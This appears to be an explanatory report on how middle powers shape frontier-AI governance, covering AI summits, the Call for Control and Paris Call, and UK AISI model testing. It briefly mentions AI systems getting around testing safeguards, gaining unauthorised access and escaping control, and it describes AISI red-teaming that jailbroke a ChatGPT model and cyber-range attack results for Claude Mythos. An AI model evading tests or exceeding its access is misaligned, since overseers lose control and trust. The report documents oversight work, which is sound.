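# Middle powers in AI governance: shaping global rules without frontier capability

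## What the middle-power argument claims

In international relations, a middle power is a state that has significant diplomatic, economic or technical influence but cannot match the great powers. In AI, the great powers are the United States and China, and the middle powers include the UK, France, South Korea, India, Canada and Japan. According to the middle-power argument, these states can shape the international rules for frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far) without building such models themselves. They would do so by hosting talks and running institutions that other governments rely on.

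The argument starts from the observation that a few American and Chinese companies build the strongest models, while governments elsewhere have started most of the international meetings and texts about the safety of those models. The UK held the first AI summit of leaders at Bletchley Park in 2023. Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the next is due in Geneva in 2027. But a country can host a summit without shaping rules, and the argument's proponents mean quite different things by "influence".

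### Who counts as a middle power

Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, finds no consensus definition of a middle power and no accepted threshold of population or wealth. In the sixteenth century, the Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero placed a middle class of states between the great and the small, strong enough to stand without help. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the label after the Second World War to claim a role for their countries in the United Nations. Patrick's account follows Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, who found it easier to say what middle powers are not. They cannot impose their preferences on the world, or even on their own region, but they have enough skill and standing to have influence in particular fields. Most of the G20 could qualify on that test, although some governments would reject the label, including India's, which expects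 the country to become a great power.

For AI, a table by Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, contrasts sixteen states and the European Union with two "AI superpowers". The sixteen include the UK, France and South Korea, as well as Thailand and Vietnam. The category is so broad that evidence about one member is of little use for judging the others.

The older foreign-policy literature describes several ways such states gain influence. They build coalitions around a single issue, which pools their votes and money. They specialise, so that larger states come to need their expertise, which the political scientist Andrew Cooper called "niche diplomacy". They also mediate between rivals, which works when neither side has much to fear from them. Higgott (2026), who helped to develop the view that conduct rather than size makes a middle power, now thinks the classic picture of selfless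 "good international citizens" was always overstated. Today's middle powers hedge by keeping ties with both great powers and choosing between them issue by issue. Higgott adds that the US government has little patience for allies who propose alternative policies.

Patrick offers a partly encouraging precedent. In 2021 France and Costa Rica led a coalition to protect 30% of the planet's land and sea, and the parties to the UN biodiversity convention adopted that target within two years. This shows that middle powers can write a headline goal into a global agreement. But the United States has never joined the convention, so the precedent leaves open what happens when a great power has to be bound by such an agreement.

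### Why these states lack frontier models

Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and few organisations own them. In her April 2026 speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, UK technology secretary Liz Kendall said that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60% a year earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates a similar share but a slower rise, from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, while all Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

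Counting by location instead of ownership changes China's share but has little effect on other countries' shares. As of May 2025, Epoch AI placed about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in the United States and 15% in China. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

Spending will not close the gap soon. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the same five companies' expected capital spending in 2026 at more than $700 billion. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the British government, the largest public spender on AI in Europe, committed about $1.6 billion in AI contracts from 2013 to 2024. The comparison is rough, since it sets private investment against public contracts and not all of the $700 billion is for AI, but even a large correction would leave the two sums far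 apart.

Some countries are hard to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and helps build some of the strongest models in the world, but its parent company is American and, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, owns the computing fleet. The UK therefore has the researchers but not control. Mistral, in Paris, is independent and still develops its own models, though Brookings describes a growing reliance on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for finance and customers. Canada has Cohere, which builds language models mainly for businesses, and the Indian government backs domestic developers such as Sarvam AI.

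South Korea comes closest to an exception. Its science ministry counts eight Korean systems among the notable AI models of 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese, and Korean developers added four more in the first half of 2026. "Notable" is a lower standard than "frontier", and Brookings judges that the Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones. Japan's new industrial AI venture, Noetra, plans to train on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so US export rules will apply to it too.

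Such dependence has practical consequences. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable systems. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both systems for all users, including governments that had no part in the decision, until the US government lifted the controls.

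### The argument step by step

Supporters rarely set out their reasoning in full, but it comes to this:

1. International rules for frontier models need a host whom rival governments will accept, evidence that they all trust, and wording that they can all sign.
2. Supplying these things costs far less than training a frontier model.
3. A state without a frontier model can therefore supply them.
4. A state that supplies them gains a say in what the rules contain.

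The recent conduct of the great powers lends some support to the need for an acceptable host. The US government leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories concerned with AI supply chains. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. In a draft letter reported by Reuters and discussed by Brookings, the State Department would tell governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" at odds with American expectations. Neither great power is likely to accept rules drafted in the other's group, which leaves room for a third party to host. But if US officials ever send the letter, they could use it against a third party's forum as easily as against China's.

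The argument is hard to dispute on cost, since a mid-sized government can easily afford a conference, a secretariat and a staff of technical testers. But pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its public release, also requires access to the model. Where no law compels access, the developer decides whether to grant it.

The weakest step in the argument is the last, from hosting the talks to influencing the outcome. Engelsberg Ideas' *The tragedy of middle power politics* objects that a seat at the table does not guarantee that anyone will listen. A great power can stay away from a summit, or sign the text and carry on as before. A company can make a voluntary commitment, which no law or court enforces, and later drop it. The host has real power over the meeting because it controls the guest list, the agenda and the first draft. But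 a host that needs every important government to sign has good reason to soften the draft until the most reluctant one agrees, and the final text may then require little that this government was not already willing to do. To get further, the host needs leverage, the ability to change another party's choice by granting or withholding something that party wants.

How much this weakens the middle-power argument depends on what "shaping the rules" means. In the weakest version of the claim, middle powers influence the wording of international texts. In a stronger version, they change what AI companies do. In the strongest, they constrain the United States or China.

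Each version needs different evidence. Influence over wording requires only that a topic or phrase entered a text because a middle power wanted it there. Influence over companies requires a developer to test, delay, change or disclose something it would otherwise have handled differently, which is hard to prove because a company may sign up to what it already planned to do. Constraint on a great power requires the US or Chinese government to give up a course it preferred. Success at one level can lead to success at the next, as when a declaration's language is adopted in a contract or statute, but a declaration can also be made without changing any company's release schedule.

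### Who makes the argument, and in what form

The best-known statement of middle-power ambition is *Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026), a speech that the Canadian prime minister gave to the World Economic Forum in January. Carney described a "rupture" in the world order and urged middle powers to act together, "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He argued that a middle power negotiating alone with a great power does so from weakness, and that middle powers competing for favour undercut one another, so he proposed a different coalition for each issue. The speech barely mentions AI. Carney said in its one sentence on AI coalitions that Canada is working with like-minded democracies so that it need not choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest data centres).

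That is a goal of avoiding dependence, well short of a plan for governing frontier models. Carney conceded that the great powers, unlike middle powers, have the leverage to dictate terms. Others have applied the speech's argument to AI rules. An opinion piece in The Korea Times, for example, argues that South Korea and similar states could build the mechanisms for coordination while the heads of leading AI companies say they would welcome help.

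Kendall's April speech is closer to a programme. Kendall wants Britain to be a "keystone" of the global technology system, a partner that others cannot do without. To get there, the government would put £500 million into British AI companies and work more closely with other middle powers, including on standards for how people deploy AI. Kendall pointed to existing partnerships with Germany, France, Canada and Japan, and promised that in July the international network of AI security institutes, which the UK chairs, would publish best practice on evaluating models. The speech combines the case for convening with a case for sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to develop, run or control the AI it depends on. Kendall did not claim that this would constrain the United States, and said explicitly that none of it should weaken the American relationship.

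Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that states specialise in part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries or spread their dependence across several suppliers. All four are ways to gain control over the AI that a country uses, but a government could succeed at any of them without affecting how a company in California tests its next model.

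Academic work puts more weight on convening itself. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) argues that "governance power lies in convening the conversation rather than monopolising the technology". The paper examines 327 policy documents from the G20, the African Union, ASEAN and APEC, and finds the same ten priorities in all four. This is good evidence of convergence in what governments write, but weaker evidence for middle powers in particular, since the United States and China both belong to the G20 and APEC. The documents alone also cannot show that anyone changed course because of them.

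In *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics offers a fuller theory, which starts from the fact that nobody, including developers, can fully explain how a large AI model arrives at its outputs. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits and certificates, much as drug regulators approve medicines based on trials without fully understanding how the medicines work. Whoever runs procedures that others trust gains authority. Because the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, a trusted third party could broker between them. Tran calls the candidates "technological swing states", which have substantial technical and political capacity but cannot impose rules on the whole system.

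Tran then compares three countries. South Korea delays and hedges. It is a US ally, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, and after the American export controls of 2022 it secured waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying US equipment to their Chinese factories. Singapore aligns selectively. It cooperates with different powers on different tasks, and industry groups have adopted its AI governance framework. India tries to shape the terms of debate. As host of the G20 in 2023, it shifted discussion from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and Tran traces that language into later AI negotiations.

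The Indian case supports the claim about wording. South Korea's case comes closest to showing a swing state constraining a great power, but the bargain concerned chip factories, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke the waivers. In none of the three cases does a swing state verify one great power's AI to the other's satisfaction, which is the opportunity the theory identifies. Tran acknowledges that the paper does not offer a full causal theory and gives little attention to companies. That is a large omission for frontier models, because the companies hold what any verifier would need to inspect.

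*Middle Powers in Global AI Governance* (2026), a paper for a British International Studies Association conference in June, compares the positions and diplomatic practices of the UK and South Korea, which have both hosted AI summits. It finds that middle powers have become more important in shaping AI governance, but that the two governments have taken different approaches because of domestic preferences and different ways of hedging between the major powers. Both are US allies with strong technology sectors. If even they diverge, the united front that Carney called for will be even harder to build in a group that also includes India.

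## Summits and joint declarations, from Bletchley to the Paris Call

A summit's host does most of its work before the meeting. It settles the guest list and agenda, then sends a draft declaration to other governments, whose officials negotiate the wording. At the meeting, it collects signatures, sometimes allowing others to sign later, and announces the next host. Naming a successor keeps the series going, but the new host can change the subject, and each one so far has. The UK held an AI Safety Summit, South Korea dropped "safety" from the title, France held an AI Action Summit, and India held an AI Impact Summit.

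Middle powers had convened on AI before. Canada and France launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, a forum where experts advised member governments on using AI responsibly. Japan used its G7 presidency in 2023 to start the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, the UK prime minister, held the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to get other leaders to take up the extreme risks of frontier models, which few governments had discussed at that level. His most contested decision was to invite China, over objections from members of his own party. China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that they would work together to identify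 the risks.

While the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration did not agree to do anything about a particular model, a smaller group of mostly allied governments and leading AI companies went further on the summit's second day. At the UK's initiative, they backed a plan for governments to help test models before release. China was not in this group. The UK also used the summit to promote its new safety institute and to commission what became the International AI Safety Report.

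Bletchley is good evidence that a middle power can at least put a topic into an international text. The UK chose frontier risk as the subject, and both the US and China signed the declaration. It helped that the US government was already moving in that direction, as President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety two days before the summit opened.

South Korea co-hosted the next summit with the UK in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. The summit's most important product was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at launch and four more joined later. The original signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu AI.

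Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable, and explain how the company would test for those risks and reduce them. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company sets its own thresholds, and no outside body decides whether a model has crossed one.

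METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released theirs before the Seoul summit, so the summit did not prompt those. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published in the days before the Paris deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it that August. This is the clearest case in the summit series of a host changing company behavior, although the change was only in what companies disclosed.

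The frameworks themselves were weak. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and no company scored above 35%. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing details of the safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to rule on the dispute.

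### Paris and New Delhi

President Emmanuel Macron wanted the Paris summit of February 2025 to be about investment, public benefit and Europe's place in the industry, with safety as one theme among several. India co-chaired the summit. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries signed a declaration in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. China was among them, but the United States and the UK were not.

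The UK, which had started the series, refused because it found the text too thin, while the US government objected to the whole regulatory approach behind it. A British government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. The closest thing to an American explanation was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Minor changes to the text could hardly have satisfied both governments.

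India hosted the February 2026 summit and wanted to move the discussion towards development and access for poorer countries. Its declaration won the widest support of any summit. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (2026) reports that 86 countries signed, including the United States and China. The declaration contains no binding commitments and leaves out frontier AI. It promotes voluntary initiatives, such as research cooperation, and stresses that everyone should share in the benefits. India also persuaded leading developers to make separate voluntary promises about how people use AI and how well models perform in different languages.

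The United States signed the declaration without changing its policy. During the same summit, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any form of global governance for AI. The US government could sign because the text imposed no obligations on it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, still welcomed the declaration. He told AFP that the commitments might not be entirely substantial, but that what mattered most was that governments were making them at all.

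Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories tripled, but catastrophic harm, the subject that had first brought leaders together, dropped out of the text. Broad support doesn't always require weaker content, since great powers signed the Bletchley declaration with a paragraph on catastrophic harm in it. But the US administration at the time shared the host's concern. Once that changed, the United States declined to sign France's somewhat ambitious text but signed India's, which avoided the contested subject.

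### The Call for Control

The next attempt came from two countries that had never hosted an AI summit. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland led the release of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories pointed to recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. They made three demands:

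1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
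3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

This is much more specific than anything the four summits produced. The third demand describes a standing body with a set task, while the summits had offered only further meetings. Some of the wording is softer than it first appears. The signatories ask companies to adopt "mandatory" testing without saying who would make it mandatory, and they ask UN members only to "explore" the new institution.

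Leaders or ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed at launch. The countries included Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Of the six middle powers most often named in this debate, only Canada signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were missing. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* also listed South Korea as missing on 23 September. It cautioned against reading a missing signature as opposition, since the statement was still open for signature and the French minister responsible for AI had not commented.

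### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later France made its own attempt. On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, the president of Microsoft and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among the participants. The US government took part in the discussion but did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

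The Dutch government published the fullest version of the text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), on 10 November. It contains three main commitments, most of which governments and companies share.

The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories are concerned about misuse in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about the loss of human control over a model. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to set up a public repository that could hold testing protocols and results.

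The second concerns responsibility. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to maintain mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Covering these earlier stages matters because most previous promises had focused on public release, and a company may run a powerful model internally for months before that. Governments recognised the need for laws that clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

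The third commitment is to share information and build early-warning systems. The signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents and to exchange timely reports of serious ones, including cases where an AI system escapes control. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The Dutch list has nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Five of them had already signed in Seoul. Google and Meta also signed in Seoul but are not on the list, so the Paris Call reaches fewer of the largest developers than the Seoul text did two and a half years earlier. Google's absence matters most because the company has strong models and a large computing fleet.

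CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk. The wording supports these criticisms. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which allows a company to carry on as it does now. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this promise has no effect where no such standards exist. The declaration also sets no deadline and names no one to check progress. The Seoul commitments did have a deadline, and several companies published just before it.

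Macron defended the declaration in a post on the day of the meeting, saying that France had obtained commitments "from everyone" on the three priorities and that safety would rest on each participant's commitment. This does not answer CeSIA's objection, and "everyone" is an overstatement, since the US government joined the talks but did not sign. A better defence is that the Paris Call covers internal use and incident reporting, where even partial disclosure would give governments information they now lack. Some safety organisations evidently thought it worth supporting, as the signatories included SaferAI, which had marked the companies' frameworks harshly, and LawZero, the research organisation led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

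### Who signed what

The published lists for the Paris Call do not agree. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, names six states and ten companies, and notes that the list is still being updated. The Dutch list, dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits one company, Sakana AI of Tokyo. The wording also differs slightly, as the Dutch and French governments' versions include "verification" among the areas in need of urgent results and the Canadian version does not.

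Japan's position is the least clear. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), a Jiji Press report, says that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined online and called for international cooperation, but does not mention a signature. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that Takaichi had not signed. Most likely, Japan joined after the first list came out, and Ziegler's report relied on that list. The table below follows the Dutch list for the Paris Call and shows the position on 23 September for the Call for Control.

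| Country | Paris summit, February 2025 | New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes (press reports conflict) |

Only Canada signed all four texts. India and South Korea, which had both hosted summits, signed neither of the autumn texts. The UK, France and Japan did not sign the Call for Control but later signed the Paris Call, which does not require testing or create a new international institution. This suggests they preferred the weaker text, although France also had an obvious reason to sign its own text.

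The wider lists show how little the two coalitions overlapped. Of the twenty countries that launched the Call for Control, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on the Dutch list for the Paris Call. Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore are among those missing. Middle powers had produced two texts on the same subject within seven weeks, and most of the governments that signed one did not sign the other. The French drafters cited the Call for Control as part of the groundwork for their declaration, so the two texts are not formally rivals. But a company or a great power would have had trouble working out what middle powers collectively expected of it.

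### The routes now open

The UK has the most ambitious plan. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that, after the Paris meeting, the British government intended to take international AI standards to the G20. The UK has also strengthened ties with Norway, one of the countries behind the Call for Control. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 November, covers AI security, international governance, defence and computing capacity.

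The G20 has the right members for such an agreement, since the United States, China and all six countries in the table belong to it. But it works by consensus, so the British drafters will face the same choice as France and India, with less room to go ahead if a government is reluctant. An agreement that repeated the New Delhi declaration would be easy to reach but add little. One that included the Call for Control's demand for testing would need the consent of a US administration that has rejected global governance of AI.

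Switzerland, the host of the Geneva summit, signed neither autumn text at launch, so it has no commitment of its own to advance them. It could still invite the signatories to report at the summit on what they have done. A set date for reporting made the Seoul commitments partly effective. Takaichi told the Paris meeting that Japan's government also aims to host an AI summit soon.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. Every member state can take part, including the many that no summit host has invited. The dialogue covers only non-military AI, and its co-chairs produce a non-binding summary of the discussion. Still, the Call for Control asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms when they consider a new institution, and the dialogue is the most obvious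 place for the Call's signatories to raise the idea.

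## Government testing institutes and shared scientific reports

The companies that signed the Paris Call made a heavily qualified promise to support independent evaluation of their models. The UK has done such evaluations since 2023 through a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. A testing institute can start work with skilled staff and one developer's permission, while a summit host needs reluctant governments to sign.

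A company gives the institute access to a model, usually before release and sometimes with the safety filters switched off. The institute's staff try to make the model do dangerous things, such as explain how to produce a weapon or break into a computer network. They report the weaknesses to the company, which can fix them before criminals find them. The government learns what the model can do from its own experts, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's account. If the institute also publishes its results, governments without their own testers may come to depend on those results. If they do, the institute's country gains a say in which abilities count as dangerous and how to measure them.

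### The UK institute and its counterparts

Rishi Sunak's government created a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the idea to a Downing Street meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told Sunak that the pace of development surprised even them. The companies whose models the institute would later test therefore had a part in its creation, which helps to explain why they cooperated.

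According to its *Fourth progress report*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and had released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The government gave the institute that name on 14 February 2025. By May 2026 it had about 100 staff, some from British intelligence agencies, and £360 million (about $480 million) of government money. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million for the year. The British figure probably covers several years, but even spread over ten it would be almost five times the American one. This supports the claim that a middle power can afford to test models that are too expensive for it to train.

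AISI has no regulatory powers. It cannot require a developer to provide a model, and its researchers are not told how the companies train their leading systems.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries, many of which had British help. Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and India each have one, but none matches AISI's access to unreleased models. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Japan, South Korea, Canada and France have taken part in joint tests of AI models, and the Canadian and French institutes have published on evaluation methods. India does not belong to the international network that runs the tests.

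### The evaluation of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Six days later, the AI Security Institute published its own findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes two kinds of test.

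In the first, known as capture-the-flag, a model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve hidden data. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The other kind of test, a cyber range, is a simulated network in which a model must chain many steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

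Mythos failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-network part, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself. AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small units of text a model processes. Results were still improving at that limit, so a well-funded attacker could probably do better.

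In other ways the ranges were easier than real networks. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the tests did not penalize Mythos for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. This narrow conclusion was useful because Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful, and other governments had no evidence of their own to check the company's warning against.

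These results were soon out of date. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. An institute testing models that improve this fast has to keep building harder tests, and AISI plans to build ranges with active defenders.

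Other governments have taken an interest in how AISI works. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the following year. The Star reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach. In Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says it would be good for the US government to be able to do what AISI does. Britain is influencing a great power by example here, although copying the British approach would also make the United States less dependent on British testers.

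There is some evidence that AISI influences companies too. Its red team, the staff who simulate attacks on models, broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix the problems it reports and then report back: "They actually strengthen their system with us." Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing a government annual report, add that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. These accounts come from the institute and its parent department, but they are plausible, since companies have good reason to fix flaws that someone else has found for them. Evidence of influence would be much stronger if a company delayed a profitable release on AISI's advice, because that would cost it far more.

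### The international network

AISI's findings have more influence abroad if other institutes trust its methods. On 21 November 2024, ten institutes and government offices launched a network in San Francisco to build that trust. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists the founders as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States.

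In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became coordinator, a role that the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes as helping to shape work on rigorous measurement. The United States remained a member even though its government had by then rejected global governance of AI, so it evidently objects less to agreeing on how to measure models than to agreeing on what to do about the results.

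The members have tested models together. According to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. A country can contribute to such work without access to unreleased models, because its advantage is knowing its own languages.

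In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, as Kendall had promised in April. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains what it covers:

- how to define what an evaluation is for and choose suitable benchmarks
- how to make the results of different evaluations comparable
- how to draw out a model's full ability
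- how to keep records and find errors

The Mythos evaluation shows why these technical details matter. A tester who had stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported a weaker model. Without common methods, two governments could test the same system and disagree about whether it was dangerous.

The guidance is meant to complement existing publications, especially one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Middle powers are therefore adding to an American standard here, a smaller achievement than writing their own. The members have gone further in separate papers. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details that would help an attacker. France's institute advises evaluators with little time or computing power to first identify the decision the test will inform.

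China and India do not belong to the network. China's absence is a problem for Tran's idea that a trusted third party could verify American and Chinese AI, since the network has no Chinese member to accept its results. The Paris Call adds little to the network's standing. According to Government.nl, the call's signatories recognise that the network can help to make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions", but they did not give it new money, staff or access to models.

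### Shared scientific reports

Governments also pool evidence by asking scientists to review published research. Companies do not have to consent to these reviews, but the scientists cannot see what companies keep private.

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, was the first international scientific review of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. AISI published an interim version in May 2024, before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report summarises what scientists know and where they disagree, but does not recommend policies. Its influence on diplomats has been uneven. The second edition came out shortly before the New Delhi summit, but the summit's declaration left out frontier AI.

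The UN has since set up a second body, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces it to a UN advisory group, which in 2024 recommended a panel similar to those on climate change and atomic radiation. The General Assembly approved the panel by consensus in the August 2025 resolution that also created the Global Dialogue. The panel is supposed to supply the Dialogue with technical expertise.

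A UN panel has a broader claim to represent the world than a report that began at a British summit, but it is more exposed to political pressure. Many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries stressed states' right to shape the panel. A month after the panel was created, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that concern about existential risk was an "ideological fixation", and scientific agreement will not persuade a government that takes this view.

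Bengio is also co-chair of the UN panel, which should help keep the two bodies from contradicting each other. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. The Paris Call took up both subjects seven weeks later. But OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar request at the same meeting, and the Call for Control had already asked governments to share incident reports, so the scientists cannot take sole credit for this.

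### Where voluntary access fails

eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI already received recent frontier models before release. The US government interrupted that access within three months.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. Officials said they wanted to secure American systems first. A senior official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and offered it only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and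 Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this dispute as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

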